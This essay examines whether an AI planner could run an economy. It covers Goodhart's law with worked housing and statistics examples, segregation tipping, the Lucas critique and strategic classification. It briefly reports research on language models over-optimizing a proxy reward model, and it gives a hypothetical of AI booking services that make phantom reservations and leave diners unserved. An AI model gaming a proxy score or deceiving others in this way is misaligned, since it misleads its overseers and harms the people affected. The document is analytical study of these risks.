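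A capable AI planner could catch many false reports by checking meters or comparing similar factories. It could also pay factories in a way that rewards honest reports. Suppose two factories could fill an order, one at a cost of $70 and the other at $90. If the planner pays the winner its own bid, the cheaper factory has a reason to bid $89. If the planner instead gives the order to the lowest bidder and pays it the other factory's bid, the cheaper factory can't gain by exaggerating, because it will receive $90 whether it bids $70 or $89.

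Getting honest bids costs the planner $20 in this example, and the rule fails if the managers of the two factories agree on their bids in advance. It also works only if managers care about the money, so the planner would have to let them keep some of it. More computing power might help the planner find better rules, but it would also help managers write more convincing false reports. Constant surveillance of workplaces would reduce lying further, but most people would find the loss of freedom hard to accept.

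### Facts that people create by choosing

Sandbu suggests that AI could learn what people want and what things cost by collecting prices from huge numbers of transactions. Pirrong's sharper objection is that if the AI decided who got what, those transactions would stop, and so would the data. The planner could use old prices for a while, but in a later passage, published by Econlib, Mises asked what use the prices of 1900 would be to a director in 1949.

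How much knowledge the planner loses depends on how much it takes over. If people can still shop freely, as both Mises and Lange expected a socialist state to allow, the planner will still learn what they buy. But the trade in factories, machines and companies would disappear. The planner could calculate shadow prices for these from consumer demand if it knew what each one could produce. It would often know this for established products, but nobody knows it for new ones.

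Sony's market research repeatedly found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and it succeeded. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) points out that consumers were not asking for the iPhone in 2006 either. A planner with perfect records of what people had bought or said they wanted would have found little reason to make either product.

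The Walkman is weaker evidence against central decisions than Cosmos Institute implies, because Morita overruled the rest of a large company. The case does show the value of being able to test an unpopular idea on customers who are free to refuse it. A planner could try to do the same. Naidu proposes that governments constantly run economic experiments, varying taxes, prices and rules and publishing the results. He considers entrepreneurship a wasteful way to learn, partly because companies keep their discoveries to themselves.

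He gives the example of New York City, which demanded data from food delivery companies to set a minimum wage for their workers. The companies responded by changing when workers could log in. A wage that rose and fell with demand might work better, but the city couldn't calculate it from past sales, which already reflected the prices of the time. It would have to vary prices and see what happened.

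Running experiments is the best answer to Pirrong, because the planner would produce the missing data itself. But a faster computer can't shorten experiments on people. Finding out whether a winter coat lasts three winters takes three winters, however many coats the planner tests at once. People also have to agree to take part. Naidu warns that a planner experimenting without democratic consent would be extremely oppressive.

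Someone also has to choose which ideas to test. APG points out that in a market millions of companies, investors and consumers make that choice separately. If an odd idea has a 10% chance of appealing to any one investor, and 20 investors judge it independently, the chance that at least one will back it is 88%. A single planner who is just as hard to persuade has only a 10% chance of backing it. A planner could fund 20 independent teams, but it would then give up control over the decision, much as Hayek recommended. Twenty copies of the same AI model would not be an adequate substitute, because they would tend to reject the same ideas.

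This obstacle is much smaller when a planner copies something that already works. In an article for the IMF (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that centralized bureaucracies are good at catching up with existing technology, while decentralized systems are better at pioneering new technology. An AI planner extending piped water or vaccination would need to learn relatively little about what people want. One that tried to redesign how people in a city live and work would rely on preferences that they might form only after the change.

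### Planning inside large firms

Large companies already plan on a scale that early critics of socialism might have thought impossible. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and staff at headquarters decided what each store would stock. Some Marxist economists see companies like these as working models of a planned economy.

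The success of such chains weakens the claim that local knowledge always beats central control. If shopkeepers' knowledge of their customers were decisive, independent shops should have kept their share of retail. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the share of American retail sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. The four largest companies' share of retail has also risen, from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Better planning may not be the whole explanation, since big chains can also force suppliers to lower their prices.

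A company like Walmart plans with the help of prices from outside. Mises argued that each department of a large firm can keep its own accounts only because the materials and labour it uses have market prices. Hayek added that even a huge factory relies on outside suppliers for things no plan could foresee, such as replacement roof tiles. Walmart can compare its suppliers' prices with those of their competitors, and it finds out quickly when shoppers prefer another store. If it plans badly enough, it will lose business to a company that plans better. A planner in charge of the whole economy would have no competitors to learn from or lose business to.

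AI would also improve markets, the alternative to central planning. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that if a headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to transfer, local managers can use it too. Hayek worried about how a person on the spot would learn enough about the wider economy to make good decisions, and an AI adviser could supply much of that information. The fair comparison is therefore between an AI planner and a market whose participants also have AI.

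Companies have another advantage over a planner for a whole society because their owners can usually agree to judge plans by profit, while a society has no single measure that all its members would accept.

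## What happens when an aggregate measure becomes the target

A planner that optimizes needs a measure, whether or not everyone accepts it. Governments often choose an aggregate measure such as mean income, because it is cheap to collect and usually rises when people become better off. But a planner can raise mean income without making anyone better off.

### A rise in income that nobody receives

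A hypothetical city has two districts, East and West. Each has 60 households on $20,000 a year and 40 on $50,000, so the mean income in each is (60 × $20,000 + 40 × $50,000) ÷ 100, or $32,000. The planner clears part of East. Fifty of its poorer households move to West, and 50 households on $60,000 move from outside the city into the new homes.

| | East before | East after | West before | West after |
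|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households on $20,000 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 110 |
| Households on $50,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Households on $60,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean income | $32,000 | $52,000 | $32,000 | $28,000 |

East's mean has risen by $20,000. The city's 250 households now earn $9.4 million in total, so its mean has risen from $32,000 to $37,600. But none of the original 200 households earns more than before.

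Segregation has risen sharply. Before the clearance, each district had half of the poor households and half of the others, so the dissimilarity index was 0. East now has 10 of the 120 poor households (8.3%) and 90 of the 130 others (69.2%). The gap between the two shares is 60.9 percentage points in both districts, so the index is now about 0.61.

The whole rise in East's mean income is a composition effect, meaning that the average changed because different people belong to the group. A group's mean income is the sum of s × y over its subgroups, where s is a subgroup's share of the households and y is its income. The mean can therefore rise because some y rises or because the shares shift towards richer subgroups. In East, every y stayed the same, but the share of households on $20,000 fell by 0.5 and the share on $60,000 rose by 0.5, which raised the mean by $30,000 − $10,000 = $20,000.

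Using the median doesn't help. Before the clearance, 120 of the city's 200 households were poor, so the median income was $20,000. Afterwards the same 120 households were still poor, but the city had 250 households. The poverty rate therefore fell from 60% to 48%, and because poor households were now a minority, the median income rose to $50,000.

Reshuffling can even raise the average in both districts. If the 40 households on $50,000 now move from East to West, East's mean rises to about $53,300 and West's to about $32,600, with no change in anyone's income or in the city's mean. A planner rewarded for improving district averages could report success in both.

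The planner could have attracted the newcomers without displacing anyone by building 50 extra homes in East. The city would have the same 250 households, so its mean would again be $37,600, but the dissimilarity index would be only 0.19. East's mean would reach about $41,300. A planner judged on the city's mean would have no reason to prefer either plan, but one judged on East's mean would choose the clearance.

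Helsinki's recent renewal programme resembles the plan with extra homes. *Urban Renewal and Displacement of Incumbent Residents*, which followed individual residents through population registers, found that richer people moved into the new buildings. It also found that existing public housing tenants and homeowners became more likely to stay, and there was no evidence that the programme displaced tenants who paid market rents. A composition effect therefore doesn't prove harm, but it does mean the average can't show whether the original residents gained or lost.

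The American HOPE VI programme spent $17 billion rebuilding 262 distressed public housing developments. *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) used tax records to compare them with similar developments outside the programme. Poverty rates in the rebuilt neighbourhoods fell by ten percentage points, according to Opportunity Insights (2026), the research group behind the study. They fell because better-off people moved into new market-rate homes, while adults in the public housing earned no more than they would have otherwise. Officials who looked only at the neighbourhood figures could have credited the programme with lifting those adults out of poverty.

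### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four ways a measure fails

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued in the same decade that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. Campbell's law covers damage to the activity as well as to the measure. When a school teaches only what is on the test, its scores become less informative and its pupils learn less.

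*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), illustrates them with basketball.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than a shorter professional, because skill depends on other things too. Anyone who selects for the proxy also selects for the gap between proxy and goal. Garrabrant still advises picking the option with the highest score, but expecting the actual result to fall short of the score.

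In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails for extreme ones. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, among ordinary districts, those with higher mean incomes may well be more comfortable places to live, but the district with the highest possible mean would contain only one billionaire. Garrabrant suggests choosing an option that scores well but still resembles the cases where people first observed the relationship.

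Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. This happened in East, where the planner raised mean income by changing who lived there, which did nothing for the people the planner was supposed to help. A family looking for a district with well-off residents could rely on mean income, because the family is only choosing between districts. The remedy is to check, before acting, that the chosen way of raising the measure also advances the goal.

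Garrabrant considers adversarial Goodhart, in which people with other aims game the measure, the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

### What a noisy score costs

Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a planner is comparing many proposals and sees only a score for each, U = V + e. V is the proposal's true effect on residents' incomes, measured relative to the average proposal, and e is the error in the planner's estimate. Assume that V and e are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_e².

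To find the expected true effect of a proposal with score u, choose a number b that leaves V − bU uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V and U is σ_V², because the error is unrelated to V. The variance of U is σ_V² + σ_e². The correlation therefore disappears when

b = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_e²)

V and U are jointly normal, so V − bU is not just uncorrelated with U but independent of it. Its average is zero whatever the score, and so

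E[V | U = u] = u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_e²)

If true effects and errors both have a standard deviation of $1,000 per household, the fraction is one-half, so a proposal that scores $4,000 above average will deliver $2,000 on average. If the errors have a standard deviation of $2,000 instead, the fraction drops to one-fifth and the same proposal delivers $800 on average.

Under this formula, with equal variances, the best of ten proposals will score about $2,180 on average and deliver $1,090, while the best of 1,000 will score $4,580 and deliver $2,290. Considering more proposals makes the planner overestimate by more dollars, but it also produces a better result. If all measurement error were like this, a more powerful AI planner would do more good than a weaker one using the same measure.

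### Why heavy tails change the answer

Now suppose that one proposal in 1,000 also contains a blunder that adds $20,000 to its score, the size of the false gain in East. The highest-scoring of ten proposals will still deliver about $1,080 on average, and the highest-scoring of 100 about $1,600. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 will deliver only $970, because 1,000 proposals will more often than not include one with a blunder, which will outscore every sound proposal.

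A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of increasingly large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If errors are distributed this way, very large ones are rare but not negligible, so a longer search keeps finding bigger ones. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that when true value and error are both normally distributed, a very high score usually combines a fairly large true value with a fairly large error, because extreme values of either are so improbable. If both have a standard deviation of 1, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to consist of a true value of 5 and an error of 5 than a true value of 0 and an error of 10. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error.

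*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a planner who demands ever higher scores on a measure can end up with no more true value, on average, than a random option would give. This happens when the measure's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error's tail is instead light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the required score rises.

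El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) conclude in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that, for some heavy-tailed errors in a score, a higher score can go with a lower true value among the top-scoring options. They derive a rough limit on how selective a planner can safely be. When the score has a correlation of 0.9 with true value, the planner shouldn't narrow the choice below the top 49% of options. At 0.99 the limit is still 14%, and safely choosing from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, by contrast, their approximation implies that the score stays informative down to about the top one in 50 billion.

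Few social statistics have a correlation anywhere near 0.99 with what people care about. The limits would therefore rule out most optimization if policy errors had tails that heavy, but nobody has shown that they do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that systems that change their own surroundings are especially at risk, because feedback can turn small errors into huge ones.

The assumption that error is independent of the true value is also doubtful. A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that a proxy usually works in familiar conditions and fails in unfamiliar ones. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, for example, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. Optimizing a proxy can do worse on average than choosing at random only if the error and the true value are not independent. In East, the move that produced the false gain may also have cost the displaced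 families money, in which case the measure overstated the benefit most for the kind of plan that did harm.

Experiments with AI show both patterns. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models to score highly on a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. They then scored the answers with a separate "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. As training continued, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell. Independent, normally distributed error can't produce that fall, and the researchers attributed it mainly to extremal Goodhart.

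They also found that larger reward models were less prone to over-optimization, and that a larger language model did not over-optimize more than a smaller one. They warn that the second finding contradicts some of their unpublished results. When Kwa and colleagues examined reward models directly, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. These models were small by today's standards, and rating a chatbot's answer is much easier than judging a housing plan. Still, the results suggest that the quality of the measure matters at least as much as the power of the optimizer.

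### What a social welfare function has to decide

A perfectly accurate measure of every household's income would not tell the planner how to weigh one household's gain against another's loss. Economists use a social welfare function for this. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, use a family of functions with one adjustable number, α:

S = Σ w_i^(1−α) / (1 − α)

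Here w_i is person i's wellbeing, and α measures aversion to inequality. α can be 0 or any positive number except 1. At α = 0 the formula adds up everyone's wellbeing, as the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed. As α grows, gains to people who are badly off count for more. In the limit only the worst-off person matters, a position the economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls.

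Before choosing α, the planner has to decide whose outcomes count. If the planner counts only people living in the city at the time, clearing East adds $3 million to total income, but only because the newcomers' incomes are left out until they arrive. If the newcomers count both before and after their move, the total is $9.4 million and the lowest income is $20,000 whether or not East is cleared, so neither the utilitarian nor the worst-off rule gives any reason to clear it.

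The rules give different results once moving has costs and benefits. Suppose each displaced household must spend $2,000 more a year on rent and travel, while each newcomer gets a home worth an extra $3,000 a year to them. The table shows the results under three rules. The middle rule measures a household's wellbeing as the square root of its income in thousands of dollars, so an extra dollar adds more to a poor household's wellbeing than to a rich one's.

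| Rule | Effect of the clearance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Add up dollars | +$150,000 − $100,000 = +$50,000 | Approve |
| Add up square roots of income | +9.6 − 11.5 = −1.9 | Reject |
| Raise the lowest income | Falls from $20,000 to $18,000 | Reject |

Adding up dollars is a crude form of utilitarianism. Bentham wanted to add up wellbeing. A utilitarian who thinks money matters more to the poor would add up something closer to the square roots of the dollar amounts, and would reject this plan. If the newcomers gained $4,000 each, the square-root total would rise and that utilitarian would approve. The plan would still fail the worst-off rule, however much the newcomers gained.

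This makes the worst-off rule a strong protection for displaced families, but it has strange consequences. It would block a plan that gave 249 households $10,000 each but cost one household on $20,000 a dollar. Raising the incomes of 119 of the city's 120 poor households would also count as no improvement if the last household's income stayed the same. Most people would probably want something between the two extremes.

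In August 2025, Layard and Oparina asked a representative sample of 2,068 British adults how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on where the person starts. With a rise from 2 to 3 valued at 100, the median answer for a rise from 9 to 10 was 49. The answers gave an exponent α of 0.48, which is close to adding up the square roots of people's life satisfaction.

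21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them, and their answers implied almost no concern about inequality. Among those who understood completely, α was 0.61. A smaller British study that used gambles found much stronger aversion to inequality. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, then raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 12 according to the British study, and more than 50 according to the survey. Estimates of the public's aversion to inequality therefore depend heavily on how researchers ask about it.

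A planner must also choose the period over which it counts outcomes. An early evaluation of HOPE VI would have missed its benefits for children, as the first evaluations of Moving to Opportunity did. Each year a child spent in rebuilt public housing raised their adult earnings by 2.8%, and Opportunity Insights estimates that the total earnings gain exceeds the cost of rebuilding. Because those gains come late, whether the program looks worthwhile also depends on how much the planner discounts the future. A gain of $10,000 in 25 years counts as about $4,800 today at a discount rate of 3% a year, but about $1,800 at 7%.

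Age complicates this further. *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* (2026) shows that comparing the weights a policy gives to people of different ages requires a common scale for what money is worth to each of them. Otherwise, an apparent preference for the young may only reflect how much they would benefit from an extra dollar.

Chang (2026) argues in *Architectural Wisdom* that before an AI system optimizes anything, it should have to state whose outcomes it counts, over what period, and which losses it could not reverse. For example, a planner can correct a bad tax rate next year but can't restore a demolished neighbourhood. Chang's framework would make these choices visible, but people would still have to make them.

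### Whether a neutral objective exists

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) argues that an AI system can't search for the best policy until someone has defined "best", and that people disagree about that definition. The paper therefore rejects as circular the hope that AI could take the politics out of such choices by finding the objectively best policy. If an AI system calculated that a city should ban cars, people would argue about how it had weighed drivers' convenience against cyclists' safety, just as they would if a politician had proposed the ban.

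Formal work on policy choice supports Rehak's account of where the objective comes from. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (2025) compares policies by multiplying the benefit to each policy's recipients by a welfare weight, which is the social value of giving those people an extra dollar. It treats the benefits as uncertain but assumes the planner already knows the weights. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the same division in welfare economics, where values determine what counts as social welfare and science determines what people know about a policy's consequences. More data would improve estimates of the benefits but would not settle the weights.

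People's own rankings don't supply a neutral rule either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no voting rule that works for every set of individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One way around this is to measure how much each person gains or loses on a shared scale. Layard and Oparina take this approach, so they have to assume that one person's 7 out of 10 means roughly the same as another's. They defend the assumption with evidence that life satisfaction tracks people's circumstances and behaviour, but admit that the comparison is imperfect.

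Some critics object to using any single objective. Pournaras and colleagues argue that pursuing several goals side by side can sometimes work better than optimizing one. In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), Takahashi adds that people who disagree about what counts as a harm often notice different errors. A planner that adopted one group's definition could lose the warnings other groups would have given. Takahashi would therefore use AI to help people with different views understand one another rather than to choose the goal for them.

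The usual reply is that governments can't avoid having an objective, because every policy already implies one. Layard and Oparina point out that current evaluations based on wellbeing usually count a one-point gain equally, whoever receives it. This is also a choice, equivalent to setting α to zero. In their reading, the British Treasury's guidance on appraising policy already makes life satisfaction the implicit goal. An AI system makes the choice harder to hide, because its developers have to write the objective down. For example, the objective of the AI Economist, a system that designs taxes, is a measure of equality multiplied by a measure of productivity.

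One can work backwards from a decision to the weights it implies. If a city approves a clearance that costs each displaced household $2,000 and gives each newcomer $3,000, it is acting as if a dollar to a displaced household is worth at most 1.5 times a dollar to a newcomer. Officials may never have thought about that ratio, but once someone calculates it, residents can ask whether they agree with it.

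The reply is less convincing for a whole government than for one decision. Suppose the same city later rejects a plan that would cost poor households $1,000 each and give the same number of richer households $2,000 each. That decision implies a ratio of at least 2, so no single ratio fits both decisions. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) observes that a democratic process need not maximize any social welfare function. Different majorities make different decisions, and some decisions rest on rights instead of totals. For example, a city may refuse to take anyone's home without consent, whatever the benefit to others, and it isn't useful to describe that refusal as a very large weight.

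The same work still defends writing down a social welfare function, because analysts can't reason clearly about how a policy affects the general welfare if they leave that term undefined. They can write one down without claiming it is the right one. For example, they might report that the clearance passes if every dollar counts equally and fails if the poorest come first, and leave the choice to elected officials.

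Sometimes the choice of function hardly matters. If the extra homes in East cost no more to build than the replacements, and the newcomers like them just as much, building them gives the newcomers the same $3,000 benefit without costing the poorer households $2,000, so that plan beats the clearance under all three rules in the table. A capable AI system could be very useful for finding plans like this, which do better than the alternatives under many different weights. It could also show officials where the weights begin to change the answer, such as the point between $3,000 and $4,000 at which the clearance first passes under the square-root rule.

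## How people's responses undo a plan

The figures for the clearance of East are based on the assumption that only the displaced households and the newcomers moved. In a real city, some of West's better-off households might have left when 50 poorer ones arrived. White parents left desegregating school districts, and Bressler found that white residents left some of the tracts where authorities built public housing. Such responses can cancel or multiply a plan's effect, and they are hard to predict even for a planner who knows what most people want.

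### How mild preferences produce strong segregation

The economist Thomas Schelling showed how far a collective result can depart from individual wishes. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he placed 70 symbols in random order along a line, 35 of each of two kinds. Each symbol stood for a person who wanted at least half of the eight nearest neighbours to be the same kind. At the start, 26 people were dissatisfied, and they took turns moving to the nearest spot that met their demand. Their moves left some previously content people dissatisfied, and those people then moved too.

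After two rounds everyone was satisfied, but the line had become six blocks, each containing only one kind of person. On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbours were now of their own kind, although nobody had asked for more than half. A line that alternated between the two kinds would also have satisfied everyone.

Schelling got a similar result on a board of 208 squares, about a third of them empty. When people wanted half their neighbours to be like themselves, about four-fifths ended up that way, and the share of people with no neighbours of the other kind rose from about 10% to 40%. When people wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, there was little sorting. People also sorted without disliking the other group. In one version they wanted three neighbours of their own kind and were indifferent to everyone else, and just over 75% of neighbours still ended up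 alike.

A planner therefore can't work out what residents want from a map of where they live. Schelling left organized discrimination and income differences out of his model, though he thought both might matter more to American segregation than individual choice. The model still suggests that a city could stay segregated after discrimination ended, even if most residents would accept a mixed street.

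### A district that tips and one that does not

Schelling also modelled a single district with a fixed boundary. Each resident accepts the other group only up to a certain share, and the least tolerant residents leave first.

Hilltop, a hypothetical district, has 100 majority households, whose limits on the minority share are spread evenly from 0 to 50%. A planner finds homes there for five minority households, which replace the five least tolerant households. The minority share is now 5%. Ten of the original households had limits below 5%, and only five of those have left, so five more leave. If minority households take their homes, the share rises to 10%. Twenty of the original households had limits below 10%, so another ten leave. The share keeps doubling until it passes 50%, when the remaining majority households leave.

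In Riverside, the limits average 25%, as in Hilltop, but they are spread evenly from 10% to 40%. Because nobody's limit is below 10%, five minority households can move in without causing anyone else to leave, but fifteen would cause others to leave.

| Round | Hilltop, 5 arrivals | Riverside, 5 arrivals | Riverside, 15 arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 5% | 23% |
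| 3 | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| 4 | 80% | 5% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 5% | 100% |

Let m be the minority share and F(m) the share of the original households whose limit is below m. More households leave whenever F(m) is greater than m, and the minority share then rises to F(m). In Hilltop, F(m) = 2m up to a share of 50%, so any minority share above zero causes households to leave. In Riverside, F(m) = (m − 0.10)/0.30 for shares between 10% and 40%, so households leave only when m is above about 14.3%.

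The same five households transform Hilltop but change almost nothing in Riverside. A planner who had surveyed only the average limit would have thought the districts identical, but the outcome depends on the whole distribution of limits, especially on how many households have very low ones. Proceeding cautiously would not reveal this distribution either, because in Riverside nobody leaves in response to the first 14 arrivals, and then the fifteenth starts a chain reaction that replaces all the original households.

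Greater tolerance does not always keep a district mixed. In another of Schelling's examples, white residents outnumber Black residents two to one in the wider population, and the Black residents leave the district because so many whites move in. If the less tolerant whites refuse to live there, a stable mix of 40 whites and a similar number of Black residents becomes possible.

### Whether real neighbourhoods tip

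Schelling had reports of neighbourhoods that changed quickly. Russell Woods was a Detroit neighbourhood of about 700 houses. Black families began buying homes there in 1955, and the third sale convinced residents that the area would become mixed. A year later Black families had bought 40 houses. Two years after that, the neighbourhood was more than half Black.

In 2008 Card, Mas and Rothstein published the best-known statistical test, *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*. They used census tracts in more than 100 metropolitan areas from 1970 to 2000, and counted everyone except non-Hispanic whites as minority residents. For each city and decade, they searched two-thirds of the tracts for the minority share at which white population growth changed most clearly. They then tested that threshold on the remaining third, so that they didn't find and confirm it with the same tracts.

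The average threshold was a minority share of about 12% in the 1970s and 14% in the next two decades, but it varied widely between cities. Just above the threshold, white population growth was lower by 12% of the tract's initial population in the 1970s, 14% in the 1980s and 7% in the 1990s. Thresholds were higher where white residents gave more tolerant answers in surveys. For example, the difference in attitudes between Memphis and San Diego corresponded to a threshold about 7.5 percentage points higher in San Diego. In a later paper, Card and the same co-authors found that mixed neighbourhoods below the threshold could be stable and attract both white and minority residents.

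Easterly (2009) used the same census data in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The white share fell more in heavily white neighbourhoods than in mixed ones, whereas under Schelling's account almost entirely white neighbourhoods should have stayed that way while more mixed ones tipped. Many neighbourhoods did change rapidly, with the white share falling by at least 50 percentage points in nearly a tenth of tracts over the thirty years, but the overall pattern did not fit a tipping point.

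Easterly suggests that white residents' limits may vary too much for one departure to lead all of them to leave. If a third want a neighbourhood at least 30% white, a third at least 60% and a third at least 90%, a district can settle at any of four mixes. Each departure prompts others only within the same group, so the district may change a little and then stop.

*Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* (Davis, Easton and Thies, 2024) challenged this finding more directly. It re-examined Chicago in the 1970s, where Card and colleagues had found a threshold of 5.7% and an especially large drop beyond it. Davis and colleagues found that the drop came mainly from white families moving into new, thinly populated suburbs with few minority residents. These moves raised growth below the threshold, which made it look as though whites were fleeing neighborhoods above it.

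They then repeated the analysis for all the cities, using newer statistical methods and leaving out tracts whose population grew by more than 60%. If whites were leaving at a threshold, removing fast-growing suburbs shouldn't have mattered, but the estimated drops shrank to almost exactly zero in all three decades.

This is strong evidence against the original estimates, though one of them is harder to attribute to new suburbs. Card and colleagues found that in tracts with little land left to build on, white growth in the 1990s was 4.7 points lower beyond the threshold, and minority growth was higher by the same amount. That estimate also used the older methods, so newer methods may not reproduce it either.

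Davis and colleagues found that neighbourhoods can change drastically, but that most such change happened at the edges of existing racial clusters, as it might if people care about nearby streets as well as their own. In *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change*, Bayer, Casey and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence that homeowners react to the race of their closest neighbours. They compared homeowners who got a new neighbour of a different race next door with others on the same block who got one slightly further away. Both Black and white homeowners were more likely to move when the new neighbour was next door.

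A planner can therefore expect people to respond to their neighbours, but has no reliable threshold to plan around. Thresholds may also change considerably over time. *Outside Options (Now) More Important than Race in Explaining Tipping Points* (Blair, 2017) estimated, by a different method, that the average tract's tipping point rose from 15% in 1970 to 42% in 2010. *Beyond Racial Attitudes* (Blair, 2023) reports that differences between cities' tipping points also came to depend less on white residents' racial attitudes and more on where else those residents could live. Tipping points therefore depend partly on the alternatives available, which a housing programme can change.

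Schools present the same difficulty. *School segregation and the identification of tipping behavior* (Caetano and Maheshri, 2017) found that some Los Angeles schools had tipping points and others didn't, and that the points varied widely. Rapid change can also have a simpler cause. *Explaining Recent Trends in US School Segregation*, also by Caetano and Maheshri, attributes the trends from 2002 to 2018 mainly to Hispanic immigration and not to parents choosing schools by race.

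### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasts based on past behaviour can fail when the government changes its policy, because people's behaviour depended partly on the old policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique. He was mainly disputing the belief that governments could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

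unemployment = 6% − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years inflation has averaged 2%, so people expect 2%. Unemployment was 5% in years when inflation happened to be 4%, and 7% in years when inflation was zero. A planner concludes that each extra point of inflation cuts unemployment by half a point, and raises inflation to 6% to bring unemployment down to 4%.

This works at first. But once workers and firms expect 6% inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 6%. The planner's data were accurate, but they came from a period when people expected 2%. Goodhart's law describes the same kind of breakdown, and Lucas explained why it happens.

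Riverside could fail in the same way. Past records might show that a 5% minority share is stable there, because newcomers had arrived through ordinary house sales and nobody expected many more. The city then announces a programme to house 15 minority families, and five have moved in so far. If residents act on the share they expect, the households with limits below 15% will leave straight away, and the district will tip while the share is still only 5%. Schelling recognized that people might leave in anticipation, as some apparently did in Russell Woods, but only if they had a reason not to wait, such as fear of selling at a loss.

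Lucas proposed modeling what a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and firms' technology, and then working out how people would behave under the new policy. This is difficult because preferences may change too. Some economists think the problem Lucas identified is often small. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued in 2003 that people may hardly adjust their expectations when a change is modest and resembles earlier ones. On that view, past data are a reasonable guide to the effects of raising interest rates slightly, but not to those of completely redesigning a city.

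### When people change what is measured

People can also respond to a plan by changing the information the planner uses. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification, a term from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. In their model, the planner publishes a rule for sorting people, and each person then decides whether a better result is worth the effort or expense of changing their data.

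Suppose an agency pays $1,000 to anyone who scores at least 50 on a scale of need, and each false point costs an applicant $100 in time and paperwork. Anyone with a true score of at least 40 can afford to reach 50. An agency that expects this can raise the cut-off to 60, so that applying is worthwhile only for people with true scores of at least 50. The agency now pays the right people, but someone with a true score of 52 has to spend $800 on exaggeration to get the $1,000.

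The solution works less well when false points cost some people more than others. A person with a skilled adviser might pay $50 per false point and add 20 points, while someone without help might pay $200 per point and add only five. With the cut-off at 60, the agency would pay the first person if their true score were 40 but refuse the second if theirs were 54. Raising the cut-off further would exclude more of the people who are least able to manipulate their scores.

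Colombia's government used a poverty score from 0 to 100, called SISBEN, to decide who could receive social benefits. Urban households generally qualified if they scored below 47. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that a sharp surplus of households appeared just below this cut-off soon after the government gave local officials the scoring formula in 1997. The surplus was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that some officials were altering scores to win votes.

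The unusual pattern showed that someone had manipulated the scores, but not which households had benefited. Keeping the formula secret would have made it harder to manipulate scores, but also harder for a family to show that its score was wrong.

### Whether a planner can anticipate the response

An AI planner could try to predict all these responses before choosing a policy. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the usual way of building AI prepares it poorly for this. Developers mostly train and test systems on data that do not react to them. But once a system is in use, people change their habits, institutions revise their rules and other AI systems adapt. The more aggressively a system exploits a past pattern, the more reason others have to change their behavior, so a more capable system could make the pattern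 break down sooner.

In one hypothetical case, three AI services compete for restaurant tables by making phantom bookings. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a meal even though there are empty tables. Each service is good at the task its developers set, but the result is bad for nearly everyone.

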